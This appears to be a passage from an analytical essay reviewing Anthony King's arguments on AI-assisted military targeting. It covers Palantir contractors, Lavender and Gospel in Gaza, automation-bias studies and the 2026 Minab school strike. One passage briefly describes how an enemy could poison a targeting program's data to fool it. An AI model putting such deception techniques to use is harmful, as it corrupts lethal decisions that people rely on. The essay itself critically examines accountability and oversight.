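King thinks this relationship differs from the older military-industrial complex. An army can operate a tank without its manufacturer, but targeting software needs constant adjustment because the enemy changes its vehicles, radios and habits. Most of the people who can adjust it work for the company. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King describes Palantir contractors working forward with the task force. He also argues that such dependence gives companies influence over strategy. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukrainian forces rely.

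In return, the companies get combat data as well as money. The Insider calls Ukraine Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI and lists four Ukrainian ministries among the company's clients. Combat data is hard to obtain in peacetime, and a company that has trained its models on it has an advantage when selling to other armies.

### Civilians in the kill chain

King's main ethical concern is that armed forces are bringing in civilian engineers and data scientists to help find targets. He writes that "civilian contractors were being integrated into the kill chain", and that the military-tech complex may be undermining the norms and laws of war, though he does not say which laws.

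King's evidence in the article is Summers and the data cell. FedScoop reports that the corps hired Summers under a scheme that brings outside experts into government, so he was not a contractor in the usual sense. The Palantir staff in the 2025 book are a better example because they answered to a company as well as to a general.

The main legal question is whether such people take a direct part in hostilities. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as" they do. In guidance from 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

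- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict against the other.

The second condition matters most for software. The ICRC counts analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces as direct participation, but generally not designing or producing weapons. Applied to a headquarters like the one in Wiesbaden, the test might give these results:

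| Civilian's work | Direct part in hostilities? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes mapping software in California for many customers | No | Many steps separate the work from any attack. |
| Keeps the headquarters' servers running | Probably not | The work supports the headquarters in general. |
| Retrains a program to recognise a new Russian command vehicle | Disputable | This builds general capacity, unless it is for a particular planned strike. |
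| Confirms a match and sends the coordinates to a gun crew | Probably yes | This is tactical intelligence for a specific attack. |

One engineer might do all four jobs in a month, and the third and fourth in a single night. The enemy may lawfully attack engineers while they take a direct part in hostilities. If captured, they can be prosecuted for acts that would be lawful for a soldier. Engineers who take no direct part are still in danger when they work in a military headquarters, because it is a lawful target. What counts as a direct part is also contested, and the US Defense Department does not accept all of the ICRC's guidance as binding law.

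The danger was fairly remote for a contractor in Wiesbaden, since a Russian strike there would have been an attack on a NATO country. It is much greater for contractors inside Ukraine and for ordinary Ukrainians. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a war in which civilians' phones act as sensors and armed forces use their posts in real time. A villager who reports a passing tank so that artillery can hit it may be closer to direct participation in hostilities than most of Palantir's staff. King's focus on contractors leaves out these civilians, a larger group with no employer to train or insure them.

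In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) argue that the law of war clearly applies to military AI, but that it binds states and does not require companies to make their products comply. A government could therefore buy a system and then find that it cannot lawfully use it. Sari and Evans criticise the British Ministry of Defence, whose main guidance on the subject has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires and tell companies early in development.

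They also distinguish between a program that labels an object as a certain type of vehicle, which is a finding of fact, and one that decides whether the vehicle is a lawful target, which is a legal judgement. Operators remain responsible for both, even if they cannot see how the program reached its answer.

Cullen, writing a month later and not in reply to them, gives a reason to doubt that responsibility divides so neatly. She argues that the settings of an AI-supported weapon reflect choices by its designers as well as its users. She sees little difficulty in holding a state responsible for what its software does, but much more in holding individuals to account. If the soldier who fires has too little information to challenge a target, responsibility may move up the chain of command, though it is unclear how far. Jacobin's review *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* broadly agrees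 with King but takes a more suspicious view, arguing that armed forces keep just enough human control to deflect blame.

Sari and Evans describe who has the legal duty and Cullen describes who shaped the result, so both can be right. The contractors King describes make it harder to close the gap between legal duty and influence over the result. Legal requirements set early in development can govern the software a company delivers. They are less useful when an engineer in the headquarters changes the software during an operation, perhaps by lowering the confidence level at which it proposes a target, and no lawyer reviews the change before the next strike.

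## How much people decide when software proposes the targets

People kept the authority to decide in both of King's cases. In Liverpool, that authority belonged to COVID Gold Command, a group of leaders from local government, the health services, the police and other bodies. In the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian forces decided whether to fire at the locations they received. King and his critics disagree about how much this authority matters when software has already selected what the officer sees.

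### What King leaves to people

In King's account, algorithms only sift through more data than analysts could read and flag patterns in it. People decide what to look for, clean and organise the data, adjust the algorithms, corroborate the results and decide whether to act. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King describes AI as "a manifestation of collective human expertise".

King's practical reason for keeping people involved is that data can be wrong. He warns in the 2024 article that it may be biased or corrupted, or that an enemy may poison it with false information. If an enemy learns that the software marks a barn as an ammunition store when lorries visit it at night, they can send lorries to an empty barn.

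King's main example of failure is the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel had used AI heavily against Hamas in 2021 and watched Gaza with a dense network of sensors. Hundreds of Hamas fighters still crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and abducted more than 200. King writes that AI "did not help Israel at all" and concludes that people remain essential.

The attack shows that a well-equipped army can miss a threat, but it is weak evidence that people make up for the failings of machines. King mentions that Egypt warned Israel days earlier. The New York Times later reported that Israeli officers had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year in advance and judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. On that account, people had the information they needed and misread it.

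### Prediction and judgement

King draws on an article in International Security by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who separate prediction from judgement. Prediction means using known data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a barn contains ammunition, while judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Machines have made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more valuable. They add that AI works best with good data and clear aims, both of which are often lacking in war.

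A simple sum shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the barn is an ammunition store, *B* the benefit of destroying a real store, and *H* the harm of hitting a family's barn by mistake. Leaving aside the law, which sets its own limits, a strike is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

A commander who thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good should strike only if *p* is above 90%. One who weighs them equally should strike if it is above 50%. If a program estimates *p* at 80%, the first commander should hold fire and the second should attack, so somebody still has to decide *H* even when the program supplies *p*.

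The distinction supports King, but a headquarters can set the threshold once and let software apply it to thousands of cases. People have then judged a whole class of targets, and perhaps nobody has thought about this particular barn.

### From human-machine to military-tech teams

In his 2025 book, King explains why he prefers the term "military-tech teaming" to "human-machine teaming". He thinks the usual term credits a tool with agency it does not have and hides the people who keep it working. His examples of tools that depend on such people include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and the systems that financial firms use to check compliance.

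Reviewers have mostly welcomed this approach. Lawrence Freedman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* (2026), highlights the book's attention to social and political causes rather than technology alone. The reviewer in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* finds substantial evidence for King's view that AI mainly augments human judgement.

Amer Alnajar, of Kennesaw State University, also praises the book but thinks its evidence from Gaza creates a problem King does not solve. King writes that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight. An officer may have full legal power to refuse a target but no time, information or encouragement to do so. Alnajar also complains that King mentions automation bias only once and never applies it to his cases.

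### Gospel and Lavender

The evidence concerns two Israeli programs: Gospel, which proposes mainly buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Alnajar takes three figures from King's book: Gospel raised the number of new targets from 50–100 a year to 100 a day, Lavender raised it to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male.

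The Gospel figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet, he said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. He said Israel attacked about half of them. Kochavi was praising the system, so he had little reason to understate its output.

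The 20-second figure comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the program right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use.

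The figure of 428 is more doubtful. In November 2023 the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 428.6 a day. If the figure comes from that statement, it counts everything Israel attacked, including buildings, and not the names Lavender proposed.

If the figures are taken at face value, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of a day's 428 targets would finish in about 2 hours 23 minutes. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent more than 11 minutes on each target. Even if they had checked all 37,000 names over those 35 days, they would have had about four and a half minutes for each name.

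If the officers' account is right, the army decided that a 20-second check of each target was enough. The volume of targets did not force anyone to check that quickly. This supports King's claim that deferring to AI is a human choice, but calling that choice "collective" obscures who made it. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate for the whole list makes a different decision from the officer who then reviews dozens of names a day.

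More time might not have helped much either. The officers checked that the target was male because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. chorrocks remarks that Israel presented its software as an achievement until people began asking questions, and then as a database. Part of the officers' account could still be true, since a database can also produce a list of names. The two sides differ most over how carefully analysts checked that list. The officers are anonymous, but their description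 is first-hand and specific, whereas the military described what its rules required, and officers may have broken those rules.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments partly support the worry that people defer too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI program before deciding. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

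In a study published in Scientific Reports in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then classified one of the images from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

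These participants were not trained targeting officers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The robot experiment also used a task hard enough that people had good reason to doubt themselves. The results therefore show that automation bias can affect decisions of this kind, but not how large the effect is in a real headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn's finding also offers King some support that he does not use. If people who understand AI well are less likely to over-trust it, engineers working beside officers may help the officers question its output.

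### The war with Iran in 2026

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a harder test because the United States used targeting software on a much larger scale. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes the same count to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, and gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April.

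A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer than that to check each target. Several people can check targets at once, and planners can prepare a list of fixed sites years in advance.

Accounts also differ on what the software did. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior American officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day while running inside Maven. But a New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes Claude as working with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, without directly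 creating targets. American officers in Wiesbaden had used the same phrase for locations they passed to Ukraine. In the targeting cycle, offering such a point to an officer who is choosing what to attack is very close to nominating a target.

Commentators often add that about 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. The figures come from Probasco's 2024 study of XVIII Airborne Corps, which compared the corps's small targeting team, using Maven, with the far larger American staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison predates the war with Iran and measures how much work a team can handle, but not how often the team is right.

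### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. The Pentagon almost immediately received evidence of what had happened, but the Associated Press (2026) found that it had released no formal findings more than 120 days later.

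The error began long before the war. The United States had classified the site as a military facility before it became a school. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a summary of American reporting on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

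People therefore disagree about whether to blame AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor adds that reviewers with old data would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* comes closest to King's view. It says that AI depends on its data, that the data were probably out of date, and that people still validated the strike.

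By September the account had changed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes, although Erfan's headline mentions only AI. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

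According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". This account and Bloomberg's could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program or at an earlier stage. But the fault in Bloomberg's account is that people trusted the software too much, while in CNN's it is that they ignored its alerts.

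Neither account requires AI to have invented the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the usual question, whether AI mistook a school for a base, is too narrow, because software also changes the conditions in which people judge intelligence. This argument fits the evidence from Minab better than either simple verdict. The bad record was a human failure, but the belief that Maven would catch it may have given people one less reason to check.

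King's emphasis on organisation also holds up well here. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) uses his book to argue that the structure around the software matters as much as its capabilities. A person noticed that the site had changed, but the information did not reach those who approved the strike, so simply keeping "a human in the loop" would not have fixed the problem.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes moving human judgement earlier, to when people have full information and no time pressure. This would suit a fixed site like the one in Minab, which analysts could have examined for years. But an early judgement is safe only if someone checks before the strike that the facts still hold.

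CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help because a program can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites far faster than analysts can. The original mistake could also happen again if officers assume the new program catches everything.

### Authority, time and the ability to notice an error

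Much of the dispute comes from treating human control as a single thing. A person may have the authority to stop a strike but no time to examine it, or may have the time but no information that would reveal a mistake.

| Case | Who had authority | Time to check | Chance of noticing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | COVID Gold Command | Days for later sites | Good: visitor counts soon exposed a poor site |
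| Support to Ukraine in 2022 | Ukrainian forces decided whether to fire | King gives no figures | King gives no figures |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Israeli officers | About 20 seconds | Poor: the check could show only that the target was a woman |
| Minab | Probably an American officer | Not public, but the site had changed by 2018 | Good for anyone with recent images, poor for anyone relying on the old record |

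King's evidence is mainly about authority and who works in the headquarters. It shows convincingly that software did not replace commanders and that officers needed technical experts to use it. He reports the 20-second checks in Gaza but treats deference to the software as one more human decision. He says least about whether people could notice an error. Of his two original cases, only Liverpool has a clear record of people finding and correcting mistakes, and they did so only after the sites had opened.
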